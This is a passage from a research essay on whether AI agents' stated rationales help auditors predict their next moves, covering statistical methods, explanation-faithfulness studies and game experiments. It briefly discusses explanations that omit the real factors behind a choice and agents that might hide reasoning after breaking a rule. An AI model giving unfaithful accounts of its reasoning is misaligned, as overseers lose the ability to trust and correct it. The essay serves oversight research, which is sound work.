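The two forecasts were both right or both wrong on 182 of the 200 moves, so only the other 18 can show which forecast is better. These split 12 to 6. If the rationales made no difference, each forecast would be equally likely to be the right one on each of the 18 moves, and a split at least this uneven would occur 24% of the time (exact McNemar test, p ≈ 0.24). The 200 moves therefore don't settle whether the rationales help.

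*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 such disagreements and an approximation otherwise. If the true gain were 3 points and the forecasts disagreed as often as they do here, the auditor would need roughly 800 independent rounds for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

Comparing the forecasts round by round makes the test more sensitive. If the auditor treated 175 and 181 as scores from two unrelated tests, the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate, would be 3.1 points. Pairing the forecasts reduces it to 2.1 points, which puts the 95% confidence interval for the gain at about −1 to 7 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing wherever two systems answer the same questions. Averaging repeated forecasts for each round also reduces noise from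 the predictor's own randomness. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), controlled experiments can then detect differences several times smaller.

Even this interval is too narrow if predictions for rounds in the same match tend to be right or wrong together, as they probably will be. If the predictor misreads "I will keep testing them" in round 3, it may get rounds 4 to 9 wrong for the same reason, and those six errors would amount to one piece of evidence.

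Suppose the 12 corrections came from only two matches, six from each, and the 6 new errors all came from a third. Grouping the results by match then raises the standard error from 2.1 points to 5.2, and the interval runs from −7 to 13. In Miller's real data, grouping questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. Ignoring such problems seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

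The auditor can estimate the uncertainty in the gain with a bootstrap, which needs little mathematics. The auditor draws 20 matches at random, with repeats allowed, from the 20 held-out matches and recalculates the gain from all their rounds. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. Drawing individual rounds instead would treat rounds from the same match as independent and make the result look more certain than it is. For the same reason, playing 80 more matches gives the auditor more information than playing four times as many rounds in the same 20.

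### The ceiling that chance sets

A forecast can be wrong because the agent's choice was partly random. Suppose the auditor can restart the agent from each saved point in its log, with exactly the same prompt, and record its move many times over. If always guessing its most likely move is right 95% of the time, no forecast made before the move can do better on average. The highest possible NSG is then:

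(0.95 − 0.875) / (1 − 0.875) = 60%

The observed 24% is two fifths of the achievable maximum, which makes it better than it first looked. If an agent chooses between three moves at random, the baseline already reaches the ceiling of one third, so even perfectly honest rationales would score zero.

Mayne and colleagues estimated this ceiling by having two models answer the same questions repeatedly. The highest possible NSG was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, more than twice what either model's explanations achieved, so randomness explained less than half of the shortfall.

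Using only a few restarts at each point makes the ceiling seem higher than it is. If an agent chooses between two moves by coin toss, the more frequent move in three restarts will make up 75% of them on average, even though both moves are equally likely. The auditor can correct for this by finding the most frequent move in one set of restarts and measuring how often it occurs in another. Someone who has only the log can't measure the ceiling, so they should not assume that a low NSG means the rationales are poor.

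### When the text gives the answer away

A rationale can raise accuracy just by stating the answer, which researchers call label leakage. This is a particular problem in same-step tests. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in a set of commonsense questions and 97% of the time in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They wanted to know whether explanations contained anything useful besides the answer, though they didn't regard leaking explanations as bad.

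Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), first has a predictor guess the model's answer from the explanation alone, without the question. If the guess is right, the explanation counts as leaking. LAS then calculates the simulatability gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and takes the plain average:

LAS = ½ (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

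Weighting the two groups equally keeps the leaking group from dominating the score just because it is larger. Suppose the predictor in the running example correctly predicts the next move from the earlier rationales alone in 150 of the 200 rounds. In those rounds, adding the rationales fixes 11 errors and causes 1, a gain of 6.7 points. In the other 50, it fixes 1 and causes 5, a loss of 8 points. The gain over all 200 rounds is 3 points, but the LAS, the average of the two groups' results, is −0.7.

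The adjustment made a large difference in Hase and colleagues' experiments. With one type of model-written explanation, the predictor was 93.7% accurate on the sentence task, but LAS was −15.8 points because the non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the predictor. Human explanations had an LAS of 4.3 on that task and 14.7 on the commonsense questions. Three of the researchers also did the predictor's task themselves on 600 examples. Their judgments of which explanations leaked correlated fairly well with the automatic ones (0.53), but the gains on individual examples correlated less well (0.29).

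LAS is a harsh test in a game with two moves. When a predictor sees only the rationale and must choose between cooperation and defection, every "non-leaking" rationale is one that led it to the wrong move, so some of the loss in that group comes from how the group is defined. The predictor will also guess many moves correctly by luck, so the "leaking" group will include rationales that don't reveal the move.

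*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) raises another objection to LAS, which is undefined if every rationale leaks. Its alternative uses a small model to find the words that give away the answer, rewrites them to suit each possible answer, and trains the predictor to rely on whatever stays the same. In a test on yes-or-no questions with human-written facts as explanations, adding a sentence that stated the answer raised an unadjusted information score from 0.121 to 0.673, but raised the RORA score only from 0.115 to 0.119.

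Next-step prediction removes the most obvious leak because the predictor never sees the rationale for the action it is forecasting. *ALMANACS* (Mills et al.) follows the same principle, giving predictors explanations only for other questions. But an agent's earlier rationale can still reveal its next action, for example by stating "I will defect next round."

Such an announcement helps an auditor forecast the agent's next action, and is misleading only if the auditor credits the resulting accuracy to the agent's reasons. The auditor can avoid this mistake by repeating the test without the sentences that announce a future move. The person or model that removes those sentences must not have access to the agent's next action, or it may remove only the announcements that came true.

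The auditor should delete these sentences whole rather than blank out single words, because Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models could exploit the gaps. In English, for example, a blank before a verb may reveal that the missing word was a negation. Deletion also shortens the text, so for a fair comparison the auditor should delete the same number of random sentences from another copy of the rationales. If accuracy falls much more without the announcements than without the random sentences, the gain came mainly from stated plans. The auditor can then check directly how often this agent does what it announces.

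### Controls for other explanations

Even without announcements, the predictor might gain as much from any sensible explanation of the action as from the agent's own. To check this, the auditor shows another model the same history and the action the agent took, and asks it to write a rationale for that action. The substitute has to explain the same action, because a rationale for a different one would be an unfairly weak comparison. Mayne and colleagues ran this check by replacing a model's explanations with ones from models of other families that had given the same answer.

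If the predictor gets 178 moves right with the other agent's rationales, half of the six-move improvement comes from text that an outsider could supply, much as observers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments guessed people's reasons without sharing their experience. The other three moves might reflect something only this agent could reveal, but a difference of 1.5 percentage points is much too small to confirm with 200 rounds.

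Adding text can also change how a predictor behaves, regardless of its content. In cases where the model's answer stayed the same, Mayne and colleagues' five predictors wrongly forecast a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Some of the improvement could come from the content of the explanations and some from the predictors becoming less inclined to expect a change.

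To help separate these effects, the auditor can shuffle the rationales, replacing each with one that the same agent wrote in a different match after the same outcome and move. If accuracy doesn't fall, details specific to the match didn't matter. The rationales may still have revealed a lasting habit, such as "I always forgive one defection", which survives shuffling because the agent writes it in every match. Shuffling rationales between agents removes this information too. If accuracy still doesn't fall, the predictor was probably responding to the presence of text rather than to what this agent wrote.

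A rationale can also help by making the history easier to use. "They have defected every time I cooperated twice" adds no facts to the history, but a weak predictor may have missed the pattern. Xu and colleagues show that processing can create usable information, as decrypting a message does. To test whether a rationale helps in this way, the auditor has a separate model write a neutral summary of the history, about as long as the rationale, with no reasons, plans or forecasts. If the summary helps as much as the rationale did, the auditor can use it instead of the agent's reasons.

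The summary must also be neutral about motives. Chen, Brahman and colleagues compare each rationale with a deliberately empty one that only combines the question and answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Accuracy-based measures gave these empty sentences high scores because they contain the answer. A summary that ends "so the agent will probably retaliate" adds its own forecast, which makes the control too strong and understates what the rationale contributes.

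A neutral summary is less likely to match the rationales when an agent has reached a conclusion but not yet acted on it. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports that deleting all of an agent's earlier reasoning cut its score on long tasks from 0.872 to 0.675. Once the relevant code was on disk, clearing the later reasoning made no difference. These results concern the agent's own performance, but an outside predictor may be in a similar position, because a summary of the actions can include a conclusion the agent has saved to a file but not one that exists only in a rationale.

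### Reading the results

If adding the rationales doesn't improve accuracy, they may contain nothing useful. But accuracy may also have been near its maximum without them, the sample may be too small, or the predictor may be unable to use them. The auditor can test the predictor on a scripted agent that writes down the true rule behind its moves. If accuracy doesn't rise even then, a null result for the real agent is only weak evidence that its rationales are uninformative. Mills and colleagues ran this check on their GPT-4 predictor and found that explanations known to be true improved its forecasts.

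The test should also show lower accuracy when explanations are bad. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) made models justify answers they had not chosen. Predictions from these forced explanations matched the models' behavior 38.2% of the time, compared with 83.4% for normal explanations. Running the forecast twice without rationales shows how much the results vary by chance. If adding rationales improves the forecast by only a similar amount, that gain is not evidence that they help.

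Accuracy and log loss may disagree. If log loss improves but accuracy stays the same, the rationales improve the auditor's probability estimates without changing which action looks most likely. Better estimates still help someone decide when to intervene. If accuracy rises but log loss gets worse, the auditor is probably too confident in its new errors, as it might be if it treated "I may defect" as a definite plan to defect.

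A reliable loss on both measures means the predictor relies on the rationales more than it should, since ignoring them would have avoided the loss. The rationales may still be informative. If an agent usually cooperates after writing that it will retaliate, a predictor trained on the agent's earlier episodes can learn to predict cooperation from that statement, even though the statement would mislead anyone who took it literally.

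The auditor should also score early and late rounds separately, and do the same for common and rare actions. A gain that is large in round 3 and gone by round 10 suggests that the rationales reveal a habit that the auditor could soon infer from the moves alone. In that case, the rationales would be most useful for new agents with short logs. If the 12 corrections in the example were mostly defections that the baseline had missed, and the 6 new errors were false alarms, an auditor worried about defections might value the rationales far more than a 3-point gain suggests.

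The strongest evidence for the value of an agent's own reasons would be that they improve predictions more than every control does, and still do so after announcements are removed. The rationales would then contain information about the agent that is missing from both its recorded behavior and another agent's explanation, as we would expect if the agent had privileged access to itself. They could still misstate why the agent acts. For example, the agent described earlier could pass all of these tests, even though it blamed its opponent for defections that were caused by long histories.

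## What tests on single decisions have found

Most experiments on whether a model's stated reasons help others predict its answers test models on single questions rather than as agents. The model answers a question and explains its answer. The researchers then change some details of the question, and a predictor guesses how the model will answer the new version, called a counterfactual. For example, if a model says that a patient doesn't have heart disease and explains that the patient is young, a reader should expect a different answer for an older patient with the same test results.

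These tests are closer to next-step than to same-step prediction because the predictor never sees an explanation of the second answer. But the model answers the second question without access to its first answer or the outcome of that answer.

### The early results

Chen and colleagues were the first to run this kind of test on free-form explanations, in 2023. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take some background reasoning. When they asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, it said yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where pork is uncommon and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said no.

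Human annotators judged whether each explanation implied an answer to a new question, and the researchers dropped the questions where it implied none. For the rest, the implied answer matched the model's real one 77% to 84% of the time, depending on the model and the type of explanation. The explanations therefore misled readers about one time in five. The study can't show whether the explanations made readers' predictions more accurate, because nobody made the same predictions without them.

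Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent. Plausibility had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how well an explanation predicted the model's other answers. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so noise in the ratings doesn't account for this. An auditor probably can't identify the useful explanations by how sensible they sound.

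Mills and colleagues compared predictions made with and without explanations in their ALMANACS benchmark, using GPT-4 as the predictor. For each new question, GPT-4 saw the model's answers to the ten most similar earlier questions, either alone or with the model's explanations, and then estimated how likely the model was to say yes. The earlier answers were something like an agent's log. The questions covered 12 topics, including hiring decisions and moral dilemmas.

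The explanations didn't make the predictions more accurate. The benchmark's main measure of error is zero when the predicted probabilities match the model's own. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the average error was 0.10 both with and without explanations. For a 7-billion-parameter model, explanations raised the average error from 0.08 to 0.10, mostly because of questions on situational awareness, where it rose from 0.12 to 0.27.

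GPT-4 did benefit from explanations known to be true when a simple formula replaced the language model. A vague but true description of the formula cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. So either the two models' explanations contained little useful information, or the ten earlier answers had already revealed most of it. The study doesn't show which, but poor explanations are a plausible cause because both models were small even for 2023.

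### Eighteen newer models

Mayne and colleagues got more encouraging results in January 2026 with 18 models, ranging from the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They drew 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Three cover diabetes, heart disease and the recurrence of breast cancer. Three others cover whether an employee will leave, whether a person earns more than $50,000, and whether a bank customer will open a term deposit. The last contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

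Outside the moral dilemmas, both questions in a pair describe records from the real dataset that differ in at most two features. Using real records avoids impossible cases. When the researchers tried an earlier method that edits one feature at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

Five other models or copies of the tested ones acted as predictors. Each saw the first question, the model's answer to it and the second question, and made one prediction with the explanation and one without. These are the averages for nine of the 18 models:

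| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain in points | NSG | All five predictors wrong with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 6.3 | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% | Not reported |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% | 6.2% |
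| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain (NSG), which is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but above a modest size, larger models were not clearly better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, and giving models more time to reason made little difference.

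The subject mattered much more. Averaged over all the models, NSG was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. In the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models made the predictions worse, with an NSG of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. A smaller test on social stereotypes also found low scores, 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Mayne and colleagues warn that the datasets differ in too many ways to say why. Perhaps medical explanations help more because they often name a feature, such as blood glucose, that the reader can check in the next case, while a general moral principle is harder to apply.

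The models also rated their own confidence. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 11.9 points when the model reported high confidence, 10.2 at medium confidence and 4.5 at low. The pattern was strongest in commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.5, where the gains were 16.8, 8.9 and 2.9 points. An auditor could give more weight to explanations that come with high confidence, although models rarely reported low confidence and the pattern was inconsistent in the smaller open models.

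For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation written for the user consistently helped predictors more than the full reasoning trace, even though the explanations averaged 135 words and the traces 722. Mayne and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt asked for the important factors only in the explanation, and because predictors may struggle to find them in a long trace. An auditor might therefore do better with a short statement of the agent's main reasons, if the agent writes one, than with a long trace.

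### Explanations that mislead every reader

In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on which of the ten models with published figures was tested, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call the explanations in these cases highly misleading. That label is a little strong, because the count includes cases the predictors would also have got wrong without the explanation.

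One of these cases is the dilemma described earlier, in which GPT-5.2 gave inaction as its reason, then chose to swerve when the men and women switched places. In the first version, the men were in a self-driving car heading for a concrete barrier, and the women were pedestrians crossing on a red signal. The two groups had the same professions.

GPT-5.2 also argued that swerving would deliberately send the car into pedestrians, and that staying on course is generally safer. None of these reasons depends on gender. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

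These results suggest that gender affected both choices and that the explanations left it out, but each model answered each version only once, so a model that was nearly indifferent could have switched by chance. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily because it had to choose. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show whether that kind of explanation is faithful. Checking this would require many answers to the same question.

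Another example suggests a similar omission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman earned more than $50,000, mainly because she was an executive. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman whose details were otherwise the same. The explanation discussed the gender pay gap but never mentioned race or marital status.

The wider results don't support reading these examples as evidence that misleading explanations mostly hide bias. In the income dataset, explanations were more likely to mislead predictors when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

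### Explanations borrowed from other models

Mayne and colleagues also measured how much predictors gained from borrowed explanations, written by models of other families that had given the same answer. The comparison covers the top three models in each family:

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with borrowed explanations | Advantage of own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
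| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

The borrowed explanations delivered 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what predictors gained was available from any good explanation of the same answer. A model's own explanations were better in every family, by more than chance would explain, but the advantage was small. Predictors without explanations were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, so the advantage in NSG points amounts to only about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy.

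A case from the employee dataset shows what the small remainder can look like. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new, low-paid employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, while Claude emphasised that her pay and position were low for her age and education. In the second question, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about both models when they read each model's own explanation, and wrong when they read the other's. Because the models' first answers were identical, a reader could have predicted their later disagreement only from their reasons.

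The advantage might come from introspection, meaning that models can observe something about how they decide. In a summary of their paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that models learn facts about their own behavior during training. Access to a private reasoning trace can't account for the whole advantage, because the Gemma models have no such trace and still explained themselves slightly better than others explained them.

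Borrowed explanations may work so well partly because, like the model's own explanations, they make predictors less likely to forecast a change that doesn't happen. When the answer stayed the same, the model's own explanations reduced the rate of this mistake by about 18 points for Qwen 3 32B, the weakest predictor. If answers stayed the same in about two thirds of all pairs, that reduction alone would account for Qwen's entire gain from those explanations.

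This makes the choice of baseline important. Mayne and colleagues don't report how often a predictor would be right if it always repeated the model's first answer. If models kept their answer in 80% of pairs, for example, that predictor would be right 80% of the time, about as often as the average predictor with explanations.

### Human readers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as models. They collected answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 on StrategyQA, then created seven sets of follow-up questions. Language models wrote three of the sets. The other four used controlled edits: replacing a key term with a related one, changing a word such as "all" to "some", adding background facts, or reversing an assumption behind the question.

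Two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1, predicted the answers. Explanations raised their average scores by about 31 and 15 percentage points respectively. These figures are inflated because the scoring counted declining to guess as a wrong answer, and much of the improvement came from the models declining less often.

With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on follow-up questions written by GPT-4 rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, partly because it attempted 91.4% of the questions, up from 56.6% without explanations. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If a coin toss had decided every question it declined, its score would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33. For GPT-4.1, the same correction cuts the gain from 15 points to about 7.

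Human readers gained much less from explanations. Hong and Roth asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers and required a guess every time. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a gain small enough to be chance. Some of it may also have come from a second look, because participants saw the explanations only on their second attempt at the same questions.

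Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than their accuracy did. This is worrying for auditors, who may feel that a rationale has made an agent much easier to understand when it has barely improved their forecast.

Participants also described how they made each prediction. Explanations helped when they included a criterion that applied directly to the next question. For example, one participant used an explanation that mentioned programs providing free or cheaper lunches to eligible students to predict the model's answer to whether students are guaranteed lunch.

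Other explanations were persuasive but distracting. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this to illustrate how a plausible detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer can lead readers to abandon a correct first guess. They don't report how often this happened.

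Explanations also helped little when a follow-up question changed a condition they hadn't addressed. For questions that reversed an assumption, participants were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

The models agreed with these participants' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, so a forecasting gain measured with a model as the predictor may not carry over to a human auditor. Chen and colleagues had found better agreement when the task was to judge what an explanation logically implied. In the study by Mills and colleagues, explanations did not improve ten human predictors' performance overall either, although they did help with questions about hiring.

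### When the answer isn't yes or no

An agent's next action may be an email, a search query or a piece of code. Nobody can predict the exact wording, so researchers have to define what counts as a correct prediction.

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) test whether a model's explanation of one output predicts its output on another input. They split the explanation into small pieces of information. For example, if a model explains that a news summary should include the key event and any important quotations, its summary of another article that has both should include both. The score, called precision, is the share of the expected pieces that appear in the new output.

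Human annotators found 81% of the expected pieces in GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries when the model explained first and 89% when it explained afterward. For its medical suggestions, the figures were 51% and 59%. The researchers suggest that medical advice is harder to predict because a small detail can change it completely. For example, a model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but to stop taking a high-caffeine supplement if they mention recently starting one.

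The medical result is also less reliable. GPT-4 Turbo correctly split up only 57% of the medical explanations, compared with 96% of the news ones. Neither result shows that the explanations improved anyone's forecasts, because the study didn't measure forecasts made without them. Most readers would expect a news summary to mention the key event even without an explanation.

An auditor could apply this method to an agent by listing what its stated reasons imply about its next action, such as which file it will edit or whether it will ask for approval. The auditor could then score predictions of those details made with and without the stated reasons.

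### From one decision to an agent's next action

The positive results come from predictors who knew very little about the model's past behavior. In the main experiment by Mayne and colleagues, the predictors saw one earlier answer from the model. An auditor may have hundreds of an agent's earlier actions, which can reveal much of what an explanation would.

Qwen 3 0.6B, an extreme example, chose the same option almost every time. Predictors who saw one answer were right 65.7% of the time, and 69.5% of the time when they also saw an explanation. A predictor who had seen 20 answers would have noticed this pattern and probably beaten both scores without reading any explanations.

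Of these tests, only ALMANACS gave the predictor a history of past answers, and it found no overall gain from explanations. This may be because a history can replace explanations, or because the two models it used were weak. A direct test would repeat the Mayne experiment with ten past answers added to both conditions. If the gain remained, that would be much stronger evidence that rationales can help an auditor who already has a log.

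An agent's circumstances can also change more between actions than the questions did in these tests. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from Qwen 3 32B became less useful as the limit on how many features could differ between the two questions rose from one to three to five. The original experiment may resemble a repeated game with the same two moves every round, but it is much less like the situation of a software agent that has just received an unexpected error message.

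None of these tests included feedback on the agent's last action, such as that error message. If an agent writes that its fix should work and the fix then fails, its reasons for expecting success may not help predict what it will do next.

In another respect, the tests may underestimate how useful an agent's rationales are, because they can't measure the value of stated plans. A model that answers one question has no reason to plan a next step, whereas an agent can write "if this fails, I will restore the old version". If the agent can reread that plan later, it may be more likely to follow it.

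Finally, the models had little to gain by misrepresenting why they thought a patient had diabetes. Mayne and colleagues say it is not yet known whether explanations that are faithful in harmless settings stay faithful when a model has a motive to hide its reasoning. An agent may have such a motive if it is bargaining against someone who can read its rationales, or if it has broken a rule and an honest log would reveal that.

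## What games have shown: poker, repeated dilemmas and simulated crises

Unlike the tests on single decisions, games give agents feedback after each move and sometimes reward them for hiding their intentions. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 examined language models' text alongside their moves in games. None forecast an agent's next move both with and without its earlier rationales, so none measured how much those rationales would help an auditor. Most compared the text with the move it accompanied. This same-step evidence still shows where stated reasons and moves differ, and whether they differ in a direction an auditor could learn.

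### Poker: a reliable decision and an unreliable rule

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em against copies of themselves, 200 hands per model. Some of the agents had to reason first, then write a line such as "DECISION: call", then give the move in a format the game software could read. Wang checked how often the stated decision differed from the move, using two ways of finding the decision in the text:

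| Model | Disagreement, decision read from the tag | Disagreement, decision read from free text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | Too little text to measure |

The free-text method searched for phrases such as "should raise" and kept the last one it found. A sentence like "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two moves, and the search often picked the wrong one. It also found no decision at all in about half of Haiku's responses. The agents almost always did what they said they would do, and the high figures mostly measure bad parsing. (DeepSeek's figure covers only the 62% of its responses that contained a tag.)

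The parsing problem also affects next-step tests. An auditor who searches old rationales for announcements such as "I will defect next round" could make the same mistake and conclude that an honest agent breaks its promises.

Wang then tested whether the agent's decision followed from its reasoning. The agent had to write down its estimates of its equity and the pot odds, then a rule, then its decision. Equity is the agent's chance of winning the hand. The pot odds are the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call. If the pot holds 100 chips and calling costs 20, the pot odds are 20/120, or 16.7%. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if equity exceeded them by more than 5 percentage points, and otherwise call.

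In one poker hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. At those odds, the rule it had just copied out correctly required a raise with equity above 21.7%, but Haiku called. Its stated reason was that raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents."

A reader who saw the numbers and the rule but not the decision would have predicted a raise. The call was still defensible. With 100 chips in the pot and 20 to call, calling with 42% equity gains about 30 chips on average if nobody bets again, and a sensible player might not want to raise with a modest hand against several opponents. Wang's rule is a simplification, and the agent copied it from the prompt, so it isn't the agent's own description of how it plays.

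### Correcting for a cautious agent

Haiku made 1,928 decisions with readable answers in this test. In 218 of them, it gave plausible numbers and the correct rule, then made a decision that didn't follow from them. In all but one of the 218, it was too cautious, and called, checked or folded when the rule required a raise. Few of these were close cases. On average, Haiku's stated equity was 19 points above the threshold for raising.

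An auditor can use a bias this lopsided by trusting Haiku's numbers when they imply a fold or a call, and lowering the probability of a raise when they imply one. How much to lower it depends on how often the numbers implied a raise, which Wang does not report, so the following case is invented.

Suppose the agent's numbers implied a raise in 100 past decisions, and it raised in 75. An auditor who takes the rule literally and gives each raise a 99% chance has an average log loss of 1.67 bits. Lowering the forecast to 75% cuts the loss to 0.81 bits. Accuracy stays at 75%, because a raise is still the best guess. To improve accuracy, the auditor has to find situations where the agent usually doesn't raise. If the agent raised in 60 of the 65 cases where its equity was far above the threshold, but in only 15 of the other 35, then predicting a raise in the first group and no raise in the second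 gets 80 of the 100 decisions right.

An auditor can make much of this correction without the rationales. If the log includes the cards and the bets, the auditor can estimate equity by simulation, as Wang did, apply the rule and count how often the agent raised. The rationale adds the agent's own equity estimate. In 31% of the Haiku decisions that stated one, it was more than 15 points away from the simulated value. Knowing about such an error could help the auditor predict the move made in the same response, but it helps with the next move only if the agent tends to repeat the error. DeepSeek's agent may do this, since about four fifths of its large errors underestimated its equity.

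The correction also has to fit the model and the prompt. DeepSeek's agent misapplied the rule in 3.1% of its readable decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and leave out caveats about the hand, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions in a side-by-side comparison. An auditor still using the old correction would have expected too few raises.

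Wang takes that drop as evidence that hedging phrases like "marginal strength" override the rule. But the new prompt also told the agent that it "MUST raise" when the numbers favored a raise, which could have changed its moves regardless of what it wrote about the hand. And in the log that Wang prints, the remark about marginal strength comes after the decision line, so it may be only a post-hoc justification.

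### What 32,000 rationales talk about

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which the agents wrote free-form rationales. To classify these, two language models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, each coded a random tenth of the 31,949 rationales. The models recorded whether the agent mentioned how long the match might last and whether it offered a hypothesis about its opponent.

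The coders agreed on 84% of the labels for match length and 87% of those for the opponent. Some agreement happens by chance, so Payne and Alloui-Cros also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.75 for match length but only 0.60 for the opponent. (Their methods section gives a single value of 0.79, which matches neither.)

The models that coded the rationales applied the same instruction differently. Google's model counted a rationale as opponent modeling only if it gave the opponent a type, such as "My opponent seems to be playing TitForTat". Anthropic's model also counted simple reactions, such as "Since my opponent cooperated last round, I will cooperate now". Anthropic's model found opponent modeling in 85.5% of rationales, and Google's found it in 73.0%.

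The stricter definition is better for a forecaster. A stated reason that only cites the last round adds nothing to a memory-one rule, which already uses that round, but a reason that names the opponent's type might. An agent that thinks its opponent plays tit-for-tat may respond to a sudden defection differently from one that thinks its opponent plays randomly.

Mentions of match length went with different moves in different settings. These are the shares of sampled moves that were cooperative, using only rationales on which the coders agreed, with the number of rationales in brackets:

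| Agents | Chance of ending after each round | Length mentioned | Length not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10% | 87.2% (696) | 85.3% (381) |
| Gemini | 25% | 62.5% (120) | 81.6% (98) |
| Gemini | 10%, with a random player always present | 93.4% (213) | 13.6% (22) |
| OpenAI | 10% | 92.9% (380) | 87.1% (272) |
| OpenAI | 25% | 81.8% (55) | 78.4% (74) |
| OpenAI | 10%, with a random player always present | 89.2% (120) | 72.9% (59) |

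A Gemini agent that mentioned match length was less likely to cooperate in one tournament and much more likely to cooperate in another. An auditor would therefore have to learn what such a mention predicts for each agent and setting.

The link between discussing the opponent and defecting is more consistent. The OpenAI agents cooperated in all 105 sampled moves whose rationales contained no hypothesis about the opponent. But the history of the match could explain much of this link. Agents have no opponent behavior to discuss in the first round, and they have little reason to analyze an opponent that always cooperates.

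One comparison partly addresses that problem by including only moves made just after the opponent defected. OpenAI agents retaliated 76.2% of the time when they discussed the opponent's strategy and never when they didn't. For Gemini agents, the figures were 96.6% and 84.9%. This is the best evidence in the data that the rationales contain information the last move doesn't. But the comparison includes only about 23 OpenAI rationales that didn't discuss the opponent's strategy, and the agents wrote each rationale and move in a single response.

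### Where the moves leave room for reasons

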